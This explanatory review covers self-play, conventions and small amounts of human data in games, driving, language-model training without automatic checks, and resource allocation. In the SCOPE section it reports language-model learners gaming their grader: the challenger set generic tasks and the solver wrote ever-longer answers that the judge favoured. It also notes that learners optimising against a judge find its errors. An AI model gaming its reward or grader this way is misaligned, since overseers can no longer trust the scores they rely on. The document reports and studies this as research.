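Keeping left is a convention. The philosopher David Lewis used the word for a regularity that sustains itself and settles a choice between alternatives, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) explains. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives a formal test. Let J(π, π′) be the score when policy π works with policy π′. If the two follow different conventions,

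J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ,

where δ is the minimum cost of the mismatch. On the narrow road, δ is 1, which is the whole score.

A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria too, but the players can follow different ones and still get the same average result. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that mistakes also matter less in such games. In its competitive example, an AI system chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human errs. In its cooperative example, the system chooses a move worth 8 points if the human plays well, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst possible result.

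Computation alone cannot reveal which side of the road people use, because the reward is the same for both, but one look at the traffic would. If a reward left 1,000 equally good conventions, ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations could in principle identify the one people follow. A little human data might therefore be enough when the reward already specifies most of the task. But some conventions are much richer. Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents that invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

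### Two cooks in a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play on a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. They earn 20 points for each soup they serve. The five kitchen layouts called for different kinds of teamwork, and in one of them neither cook could serve a soup alone.

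For each layout, the researchers kept between 12 and 17 games played by pairs of people and divided them into two sets. They trained a model on each set to imitate human play. One model served as a reinforcement learner's training partner, and the other stood in for people during tests. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in groups of three.

The self-play agents did very well with each other but struggled to match even a plain clone when paired with the stand-in for people. The agent trained with a human model did much better on the same test, although that model was crude and sometimes got stuck walking into its partner.

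The researchers then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three of the five layouts and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. The researchers had removed 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance.

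Some failures came from the agent and its human partner following different conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a self-play agent usually expected everyone to walk in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the job. People had no such rule, so the agent kept bumping into them until they gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. An agent would wait for its human partner to serve the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the bottom one.

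People learned to work around these habits, which probably explains why the gap was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model had helped only because it behaved more randomly, which exposed the learner to more situations. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. One reason for their doubt was that a planning program that could cope with any situation still did badly when its plans relied on its partner playing perfectly.

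### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and all write their orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. A player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of all players' squares. The scores always add up to 1, but the minimax guarantee holds only for two-player games. Players in Diplomacy also have to form temporary alliances to make progress.

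In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another, so an equal share would be 14.3%. SearchBot and DipNet are earlier programs that learned from human games, and SearchBot also looks ahead. The "human-started" agent was trained in nearly the same way as DORA, but it began with networks trained on human games and kept using one of them to suggest moves.

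| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA's weak result was not due to a general lack of skill. Agents from two runs of the same program also did badly when they played each other, like drivers who learned to use opposite sides of the road. The human-started agent did far better than DORA among SearchBots, which had learned from human games, but it too failed among DORAs. The researchers concluded that the game probably has many incompatible equilibria, and that the starting point determines which one self-play reaches.

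### Varied partners instead of human data

Some researchers try to prevent narrow conventions by giving the learner many different partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Engineers run self-play several times and save the finished agents, along with earlier, less skilled versions. They then train a new agent to work with all of these partners. This agent can't rely on any single convention, so it has to work out what to do from its partner's behaviour.

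The partners are still alike in that they all learned to maximise the game's score. Yu and colleagues show why this is a problem in an Overcooked kitchen that serves both onion soup and tomato soup. Tomatoes are further away, so every partner learned to make only onion soup, and so did the final agent. When its partner tried to make tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it.

Yu and colleagues address this by giving each training partner its own hidden reward, with random weights on events such as picking up a tomato. The final agent learns to maximise the game's score alongside partners that have different goals. In their tests with people, this agent scored higher than the alternatives, and participants rated it the most helpful. The method suits domains with unclear objectives because the people a system works with may not share the goal its designers wrote down. However, the designers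 still have to list the events that someone might care about.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Kunal Jha and colleagues had found in 2025 that self-play across many different kitchens already helps an agent work with people. Building on this, Zhang and colleagues trained several agents the same way, then trained a new agent with them as partners in thousands of generated kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some expectation of what its partner will do.

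The researchers tested their agent and five rival methods with 73 people in two kitchens. Four of the rivals had trained in those kitchens, but the new agent had not. It still earned the highest scores, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner. Its training used no records of human play.

Other recent tests had similar results. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that inferred its partner's strategy during play scored higher than two alternatives in a study with 119 people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained an agent with a range of deliberately imperfect partners. The agent worked well with 40 people, although scores were generally lower than when AI agents played together.

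That difference matters because researchers often use cross-play between AI agents to predict how well a method will work with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study that would test how accurate these predictions are. People also change their behaviour in response to the agent, and *NestRL* (2026) argues that a good partner has to anticipate this.

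Varied artificial partners can therefore replace human data in some tasks, but the evidence comes mostly from small simulated kitchens with few sensible ways to share the work. In such a kitchen, a range of partners may well include one that behaves like a person. The range is much less likely to include one that speaks English or interprets a note in a patient's file as a nurse would.

### Holding self-play near human behaviour

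A more direct remedy is a KL penalty that holds the self-play learner near a policy cloned from human records. The clone, written τ, is called the anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, looks for a policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the expected score given what the other players do, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected score from action a, the best policy is

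π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ).

As λ approaches zero, the learner takes the action with the highest Q value, as in ordinary self-play, while a very large λ makes it copy the clone, including the clone's mistakes.

Suppose people keep left and the clone keeps left 99% of the time, but the self-play copies have drifted into keeping right, so that right scores 1 and left scores 0. With λ = 0.1, the formula makes the learner keep right 99.5% of the time, so the copies continue to follow a different convention from people. With λ = 0.5, the learner keeps right only 7% of the time. The copies then start meeting each other on the left, which makes left the better choice for all of them.

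With the weaker penalty, keeping left would also be stable if the copies had started there. But in Diplomacy, starting self-play from a human clone was not enough without a penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues tested agents in games with a mixture of other programs. An agent that started from human play and trained without a penalty averaged 15%, hardly more than DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. Agents trained without a penalty also became worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

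### Diplodocus among people

A single value of λ treats all players alike, but some people play more carefully than others. When Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves, it draws λ at random from a range that runs from 0.1, for players who stick closely to the human clone, down to 0.0001, for players who mostly maximise their score. Its own moves use the lowest value after the first turn, so it plays more strongly than the fairly humanlike opponents it plans for.

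Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each. BRBot had learned the best response to a human clone, without the range of player types that Diplodocus used. The rankings cover the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games.

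| Player | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person (13 games) | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are standard errors, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people or than BRBot. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. The tournament does show that both versions of Diplodocus played at about expert level for this group, and that each scored roughly twice as much as DORA. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so self-play without human data produced a mediocre player in games with people.

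Three expert players then judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent was which. All three picked one of the two versions of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three picked one of these versions as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data an anchor needs, using a method they call spiced self-play. Their reward has only three parts, whereas Gigaflow's designers needed nine reward terms to get sensible driving. A driver gets +1 for coming within two metres of its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and zero otherwise. The reward has no terms for lanes, speed or giving way.

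The researchers took traffic scenes from a large public dataset recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each nine-second scene includes a road map and the starting and final positions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The researchers used the final positions as destinations. For the anchor, they used 200 scenes, totaling 30 minutes, and cloned only the driver of the Waymo car, an expert driving by hand.

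They then trained a new policy from random behaviour for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The same policy controlled everybody in each scene. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The training program minimised

self-play loss + λ KL(τ ‖ π), with λ = 0.075.

The KL term reverses the order used in Diplodocus, so the penalty rises steeply when the learner neglects something people often do. If people brake for an obstacle half the time and steer around it the other half, and the learner brakes 99% of the time, the penalty before weighting is 1.6 with this order and 0.6 with the Diplodocus order. The training program calculates the penalty in the situations the learner reaches, so the anchor can give guidance in states that the human recordings never covered, though it may be less reliable there.

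In the main test, one policy drove the Waymo car through 10,000 new scenes while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. SMART is an imitation model, and the version in the last row learned from the full dataset of 52 days of driving.

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached destination safely |
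|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

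Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds compared with pure self-play. The resulting collision rate was less than half that of the imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. The clone used as the anchor reached its destination safely only 37% of the time, but it only had to show roughly how people drive, because the driving skill came from self-play.

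The remaining collisions were also less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% with pure self-play to 2.0% with the anchor. Over the 10,000 scenes, the number of such collisions fell from about 50 to about one.

Drivers trained by pure self-play reached their destinations as fast as they could, in 3.8 seconds on average, because later rewards counted for less. The anchored drivers took 6.4 seconds, kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Thirty minutes of human data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725 on a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving. More data did not raise it further. SMART scored 0.755, but a policy can score higher on this measure and still crash more often.

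### What the low collision rate leaves out

But the anchored drivers left the road more than twice as often as the pure self-play drivers. This cancelled out the reduction in collisions, so with 30 minutes of data the share of fully successful trips barely changed. With only ten minutes, the policy had more collisions in total than it did with no human data.

Collisions that weren't the policy's fault rose from about 0.6% to 1.3% with the 30-minute anchor. A likely reason is that the recorded traffic can't react. If the policy drives more slowly than the original driver did, the car behind will follow its recorded path into the back of it, whereas a real driver would probably brake. Conventions also help drivers anticipate each other's actions, but the test can't show whether other drivers could anticipate the policy's, because the recorded cars don't respond to it.

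Policies can also adapt to the recordings themselves. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against recorded traffic, the at-fault collision rate in such traffic fell to 0.2–0.3%. But these policies crashed more when they drove among copies of themselves. A policy can therefore have a low collision rate against recordings without being able to drive well with others.

In the 200 scenes where paths crossed most often, the at-fault rate was 2.6% with the 30-minute anchor, 4.9% for pure self-play and 2.7% for the imitation model that learned from 52 days of data. The anchor still improved on pure self-play, but its advantage over imitation had almost disappeared. When the other vehicles followed a simple distance-keeping rule that let them react to a car ahead, the rates were 2.8% with the 30-minute anchor, 3.6% with the three-hour one and 3.8% for pure self-play. Cornelisse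 and colleagues leave open how well these results would carry over to real roads.

The figure of 30 minutes also counts only the driving that the anchor imitated. Self-play took its maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes, or about 125 hours of real traffic. When the researchers used only ten scenes, the at-fault rate with the same anchor was 14%. Maps and starting positions are cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, but they are still data about where people go.

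Earlier work suggests that a small anchor isn't always enough. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) trained drivers for one billion steps, a twentieth as many. On a similar measure of realism, pure self-play scored 0.710, a method with a small amount of human data scored 0.716, and an anchor trained on a large collection of human driving scored 0.741. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the limits of earlier small-data experiments largely to slow simulators, which left too little self-play to combine with the human data. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has varied the amounts of both self-play and human data in a single experiment across different kinds of task.

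### When the reward is the weak part

A home-visit service has conventions too. Suppose one program chooses the patients and another plans the nurses' routes, and the two train together. They might start reserving the top ten places on the list for patients who need a visit before noon. A nurse who reads the list as alphabetical would miss this. Penalizing the programs for writing lists differently from how the service always has would discourage such private codes, and they probably wouldn't need many old lists to learn how nurses read them.

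The service may need more than a few old lists to learn whom to visit, despite the driving result. Reaching a destination without crashing is most of what people want from a driver, so the human data was only needed to teach driving etiquette. Emergency admissions capture much less of what people want from home visits, so the service would also have to learn from the old lists that dying patients matter, and how much.

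The service would then need a larger λ to protect what the reward leaves out. That would make the policy more like a clone, so it would depend more on good records and be more likely to neglect quiet patients. Choosing λ would also be harder than it was for driving. Cornelisse and colleagues could check their mixture by counting crashes, but the service couldn't rely on a reward it doubts to decide how much weight that reward should get.

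## Can language models improve by self-play when answers cannot be checked?

Self-play for language models is usually a loop in which one copy of the model sets tasks, another attempts them, and an automatic check gives the reward. Programs cannot check an essay, a research summary or a list of home visits the way they can check a proof or a piece of code. Four projects from 2026 tried to use self-play on tasks that lack such a check.

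### Why the work gathered in mathematics and code

In their position paper on self-play for language models, Yu and colleagues surveyed existing studies by subject and found them concentrated in fields where a program can check the answer. They connect this with the "verifier's law", the idea that progress on a task depends on how easy the results are to verify.

Checking answers rewards the solver and shows the task-setter how hard its tasks are. If a solver's eight attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, they earn the same reward, and comparing them teaches the solver nothing. With a success rate of p, the variance of pass-or-fail marks is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. A task-setter without reliable marks can't aim for that middle range, so it may alternate between tasks that are too easy and too hard. Yu and colleagues add that it will tend to repeat familiar kinds of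 task.

Even in mathematics, checks on answers can be weak, because a model can write a problem without knowing its answer. R-Zero, a 2025 self-play method, handles this by treating the solver's most common answer as correct, which can reinforce a mistake the model makes consistently.

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice on checkable tasks also improves writing. They trained a four-billion-parameter model by self-play on mathematics, and GPT-4o preferred its stories to the untrained model's only 41% of the time. The mathematical practice therefore seems to have made its writing worse.

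### Marking criteria from a document

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing score with a rubric, a list of marking criteria that the model writes itself. The method starts with three copies of one model, called the challenger, the judge and the solver. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related ones and writes a task, such as a question that needs a long answer. The judge writes criteria for that task from the source material. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs. The judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the share met. Training changes the challenger and the solver but not the judge.

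This is like an exam in which only the examiner has the textbook. The judge is no more capable than the solver was at the start, but it can compare the answer with facts that the solver had to find. The challenger's main reward is

1 − |g − 0.5| / 0.5,

where g is the solver's average score. A task with an average of 0.5 earns 1, one with an average of 0.8 earns 0.4, and one that the solver always answers perfectly earns nothing.

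Both learners exploited this system. The challenger drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the document but still produced middling scores, so Kwan and colleagues had the judge reject such tasks. The solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to favour them, so the researchers added a length penalty. When they removed either safeguard, one of their models improved normally for two rounds and then fell below its untrained level in the third, a decline that a two-round trial would have missed.

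Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, use a similar method called POP. The model reads a medical article, a book abstract or a web page, and writes a question and a reference answer. It then answers the question up to 32 times without seeing the text. Finally, it sees the text again, writes up to five weighted criteria, and marks each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. An answer's score is the weighted average of its marks. For example, marks of 2, 1 and 0 on criteria with weights of 4, 3 and 1 give (8 + 3 + 0) / 8, or about 1.4 out of 2.

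The model is then trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, and the other answers are not used. POP discards any pair of answers that differ in length by more than 100 words, so that the model doesn't simply learn to write more.

### A hint instead of a mark

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a grader. One model, the proposer, writes a question and a hint. Another, the generator, answers the question without seeing the hint. A program then calculates how much less likely the generator would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint:

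δ = average of [log p(token | question) − log p(token | question, hint)].

The average covers every token, or word fragment, in the answer. A δ of 0.05, typical of the pairs used for training, means the hint made each token about 5% less likely on average. The proposer gets a higher reward for a larger δ, minus penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. The generator also answers with the hint, and training teaches it to prefer that answer even without the hint.

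But δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether the answer improves. A hint to reply in rhyme could produce a large δ. The paper's theoretical guarantee depends on the hinted answers usually being better.

The researchers' use of δ is also rather awkward, because they train the proposer to make it large but then keep only the half of the pairs with the lowest values. They discard the rest partly because a hint with a high δ may give away the answer. In a test with one model, keeping all the pairs lowered the average score by only 0.3 points, which suggests that δ is of little use for identifying which pairs are worth learning from.

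### A game of finding the spy

Wang and colleagues' method, SpyRL, turns writing into a party game. Five copies of a model write a summary or story from the same material, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text masked. The copies then read all five pieces and vote on which copy is the spy. Because the program assigned the roles, it can check the votes and reward the voters accordingly.

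The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they attract. If the spy receives s votes and the other four writers receive an average of v each, the rewards are

spy: −β(s − v)

another writer with m votes: β(s − v)/4 − λ(m − v).

The constants β and λ set how strong the two kinds of competition are. Suppose both constants are 1, and three players vote for the spy while two vote for another writer. The spy gets −2.5, the wrongly suspected writer gets about −0.9, and the other three get about 1.1 each. The rewards add up to zero. Even a writer with the full text has a reason to write better than the others.

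Only the votes can be checked against a correct answer. The paper's pseudocode labels the writers' rewards "non-verifiable" because they depend on what the voters think of the writing. The voters are also told to look for shallow stories, weak structure and clichés, so the prompt includes the researchers' ideas about good writing. In 100 games for each kind of writing, GPT-4o tended to rank the pieces with more votes lower. This supports the link between votes and quality, but only quality as judged by another model.

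### How much did the models improve?

The table gives results for the first three methods on open-ended tests. It compares SCOPE with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 prompts collected by other researchers, with rubrics from stronger models. It compares POP with a model trained to imitate its own reference answers, and G-Zero with R-Zero. The tests differ between methods, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

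| Method and starting model | Test | Judge | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of eight tests | GPT-5.4-mini | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | Average of eight tests | GPT-5.4-mini | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| SCOPE, OLMo-3-7B | Average of eight tests | GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| POP, Qwen-2.5-7B | Health questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7 | 29.6 | 25.9 |
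| POP, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Health questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 40.4 | 41.1 | 39.4 |
| POP, Qwen-2.5-7B | Creative writing | GPT-4.1-mini | 42.3 | 44.3 | 41.9 |
| POP, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Creative writing | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.8 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
| G-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | Chat, wins against GPT-4-Turbo (%) | Qwen3-235B | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| G-Zero, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat, wins against GPT-4-Turbo (%) | Qwen3-235B | 24.1 | 27.9 | 21.7 |

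SCOPE has the clearest gains, roughly matching training on prompts that people had collected. G-Zero has the weakest evidence for open-ended tasks. Its average over seven measures rose by 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, but six of those measures came from mathematics contests and an instruction-following test that a program can mark. On the one open-ended measure, Llama improved and Qwen got slightly worse.

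GPT-4o preferred stories from a four-billion-parameter model trained with SpyRL to those from the untrained model 81% of the time on one set of prompts and 75% on another. Against a model trained with GPT-4o as a rubric grader, the SpyRL model won 49% and 48% of comparisons. SpyRL therefore did about as well without an outside grader during training, which had cost about $900 to use.

These models are all small, with four to eight billion parameters. Kwan and colleagues say it remains open whether their gains would hold for larger models.

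### Does the grader share the learner's blind spots?

POP examined its grader most closely. Using the same rubrics, the model gave its answers an average of 1.23 out of 2, while a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, gave them 0.95. When GPT-4o-mini also wrote its own rubrics, the two models' rankings of the answers had a correlation of only 0.34. The correlation was almost the same, 0.33, when the weaker model wrote its rubrics without seeing the source text.

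The top and bottom of the ranking were more reliable. In 85% of cases, the stronger model rated POP's top answer at least as highly as its bottom one. In a separate test, a model applying rubrics written by human experts did so in 79% of cases. Training only on the best and worst answers, as POP does, therefore looks sensible. SCOPE uses the scores of all the answers, so it is more exposed to errors in the middle of the ranking.

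Specific criteria seem to matter more than a capable marker. When Kwan and colleagues used markers of different sizes, the average result varied by only 0.7 points. Replacing the rubric writer with a model half the size lowered the average by 2.8 points, because the smaller model often left out facts from the document and wrote criteria that any relevant answer could meet. A rubric writer four times the original size added only 0.5 points. But a criterion that requires a date or a sum of money can only test for what the document contains, so it can't reveal anything important that the document left out.

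Rubrics also make judges harder to mislead. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 test cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a rubric, which is no better than guessing, and from 64% to 84% with one. The remaining errors matter because a learner that optimises against a judge tends to find them.

Models also judged most of the final results. Only Wang and colleagues asked people to compare the outputs. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories written by four versions of the smaller model for 400 prompts. They preferred SpyRL's stories to the untrained model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. This is the best evidence that any of the models improved by human readers' standards. However, only one student ranked the stories for each prompt, so the study couldn't measure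 how much readers agree.

Wang and colleagues also report that when GPT-4o chose SpyRL's story, the students agreed 91% of the time. This figure is high partly because the students preferred SpyRL in about 78% of all comparisons. Together with the paper's other figures, it implies that GPT-4o chose SpyRL in roughly a third of the cases where the students preferred its rival.

### Do the gains last?

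The longest open-ended test is a six-round run of SCOPE on Qwen3-8B. The average score rose by 2.0 points in the first round, then by 2.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. In mathematics, Yu and colleagues show that two models learning from their own answers improved for three rounds, then gained little or got worse. G-Zero ran for two rounds and POP for one, so neither shows what would happen over more rounds.

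Improvement also depends on training the other parts of the loop along with the solver. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the challenger after the first round, the gain over the next two rounds was 0.8 points instead of 3.4, because the tasks had become too easy. In SpyRL, freezing the voters limited accuracy on a mathematics test to about 72%, compared with 79.5% for the full method. Training the writers and voters at the same time lowered accuracy from 68% to 53%, probably because poor votes and poor writing reinforced each other. SpyRL therefore trains them in turns.

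AlphaGo Zero could keep improving for 40 days because the rules of Go determined the winner as reliably in its last game as in its first. SCOPE's judge also stays the same, but it is a copy of the untrained model, so it may become less able to recognise a better answer as the solver improves.

### Self-play against imitation

POP did better than imitation in seven of eight comparisons across four tests and two models. The imitator learned from reference answers that the same model had written with the source text in view, so these comparisons don't test POP against imitation of an expert.

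Training the model to imitate GPT-4o-mini's best answers to the health questions worked slightly better than POP, so imitation may still be the better choice when good demonstrations are available. Using GPT-4o-mini only to write the rubrics and grade the answers brought no clear improvement.

Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with DR Tulu, a system that first imitated transcripts from leading models and then used reinforcement learning with rubrics from GPT-4.1. Both started from Qwen3-8B. DR Tulu averaged 44.1 over the eight tests, slightly above SCOPE's 43.1, but its strengths were much narrower. It scored 70.1 on one research test, where SCOPE scored 57.6, but 4.4 on creative writing, where SCOPE scored 28.4 and the untrained model 24.9. The comparison is loose because the researchers replaced DR Tulu's search tools with their own, and because DR Tulu combines imitation with reinforcement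 learning.

### What the pretrained model brings

The SCOPE paper calls its method "data-free", and G-Zero's title includes the phrase "from Zero Data". These phrases mean that nobody supplied training questions or answers. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, but a language model with random weights could not write a question or a rubric. All four methods start with models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, and several of those models had also been trained to follow instructions. SCOPE, POP and SpyRL also use human documents or story prompts during self-play. In this respect the four methods are closer to AlphaGo Master, which began with human games.

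Pretraining also shapes the tasks a model sets for itself. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 tasks each without any examples, and each model favoured different kinds. They measured variety with a score that estimates the number of distinct kinds of task. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12. A collection of only 175 human-written tasks scored 20, and using it to guide a model raised the score of that model's tasks to 29. A small amount of human data can therefore widen the range of tasks a model practises, much as half an hour of human driving improved self-play in traffic.

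### Where the objective goes

Suppose the health service used these methods to train a model to draw up its Monday lists. With SCOPE or POP, the rubric might come from the service's written visiting policy. The policy doesn't mention people who sound flat on the phone, so the rubric would probably give no credit for visiting the widower.

With SpyRL, the spy would work from patient files with some text masked. The voters might catch a list that overlooked a patient's recent fall. But a list ordered by waiting time and one ordered by risk can both make full use of the files, so the votes couldn't show which one the service should prefer. With G-Zero, a hint might be to put dying patients first. The list would change, and the model would learn to follow that priority without the hint, even if nobody at the service had agreed to it.

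These methods still need an objective, which is set by the rubric, the voters' instructions or the hint. Where that objective is incomplete, preferences the model acquired in training fill the gaps. This can be worthwhile when people broadly agree on what good work looks like and mainly lack the time to mark it, as with summaries of long reports.

Another advantage of a rubric is that people can read it. Nurses and patients could correct a few dozen criteria much faster than they could grade thousands of lists, and they might notice that none of the criteria mentioned loneliness. If they disagreed about how much loneliness should count compared with the risk of an emergency admission, somebody would still have to choose the weights before training.

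## What happened when these methods were used to allocate scarce resources?

Most of the experiments so far involved games, robots, driving or text. A smaller group of projects dealt with how to allocate beds, phone calls or coins when there aren't enough for everybody. Some of these systems imitated the person who makes the decisions, while others imitated the people affected by them and used reinforcement learning to decide how to treat those people.

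### Beds on a labour ward

On a hospital labour ward, a "resource nurse" decides which room each patient goes to, which nurse looks after her, and whether to delay a planned caesarean when the ward is busy. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues studied this job with a Boston hospital in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018). With about 10 nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients, the number of possible 12-hour plans can have more than 300,000 digits, so no program can check them all. Experienced nurses manage anyway, but experts often struggle to explain how they weigh the factors.

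The researchers' method, apprenticeship scheduling, is a form of behaviour cloning that learns from comparisons. Whenever the expert chooses an option, the program pairs it with each option the expert passed over. Suppose the home-visit nurse visits a woman with a 30% risk of admission who has waited four weeks, instead of a man with a 20% risk who has waited six. The program records the difference between them, ten more percentage points of risk and two fewer weeks of waiting, and labels it "preferred". It also records the opposite difference and labels it "not preferred".

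From many such pairs, a classifier learns f(i, j), its estimate of whether the expert would choose option i over option j. For a new decision, the program picks the option i with the highest total

Σ f(i, j), summed over every other option j.

A second classifier decides whether to act on that choice now or wait. Facts about the whole situation, such as how many staff are free, go into the classifier separately because they would cancel out in the subtraction.

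One Monday list, with 40 patients visited and 260 passed over, would provide 10,400 comparisons, although these would overlap heavily. The method needs no reward or simulator and works even if the number of patients changes, but experts must name the relevant features.

Gombolay and colleagues first tested it on a mock expert, a program that assigned 20 tasks to two workers using one of three rules, depending on whether travel, shared equipment or deadlines were the main difficulty. With 15 demonstrations, the learner chose the right task up to 95% of the time. After tuning, it averaged at least 90% with five perfect schedules, or with 15 from a mock expert that chose at random a fifth of the time. This was a favourable test because the mock expert used fixed rules and its mistakes were random.

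For the labour ward, seven resource nurses played a detailed simulation for two and a half hours and made more than 3,000 decisions. Another 15 nurses then played it while the program recommended a ward, a bed and a nurse for each new patient. The program gave the advice it rated highest in one session and deliberately gave advice it rated lowest in the other. The nurses accepted 114 of the 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of the 127 bad ones, about 88% in each case.

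The program had therefore learned which choices nurses find reasonable. The study involved no real patients, so it did not test whether those choices are best for patients. Some of the bad advice, such as putting a patient in an occupied bed, was impossible to follow, so rejecting it took little judgement.

Some of the good advice failed because the data lacked a relevant feature. One room had heart-monitoring equipment that the others lacked, and the researchers learned this only when nurses told them. The home-visit files have a similar gap because they don't record the widower's flat voice. Letting nurses refuse a recommendation and explain why gives the engineers a way to find such gaps.

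The researchers' mathematical description of the ward's problem gives the constraints in detail, including how many patients each nurse can care for, but leaves the objective, the quantity to minimise, as an unspecified function.

### A head start for an exact optimiser

When a trusted score exists, an imitator can help a program find the best possible answer. Gombolay and colleagues showed this with a training game in which players defend a ship by placing decoys to draw missiles away. Players gain 10,000 points for each missile they neutralise, lose 5,000 for each hit, and also lose points for using decoys.

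In 16 scenarios, at least one player had protected the ship completely. The researchers trained the imitator on successful games from 15 of these scenarios and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each scenario. The imitator averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the human players, and beat the average player in 12 scenarios. Much of this advantage may come from imitating only successful games, and the comparison was with average players rather than the best ones.

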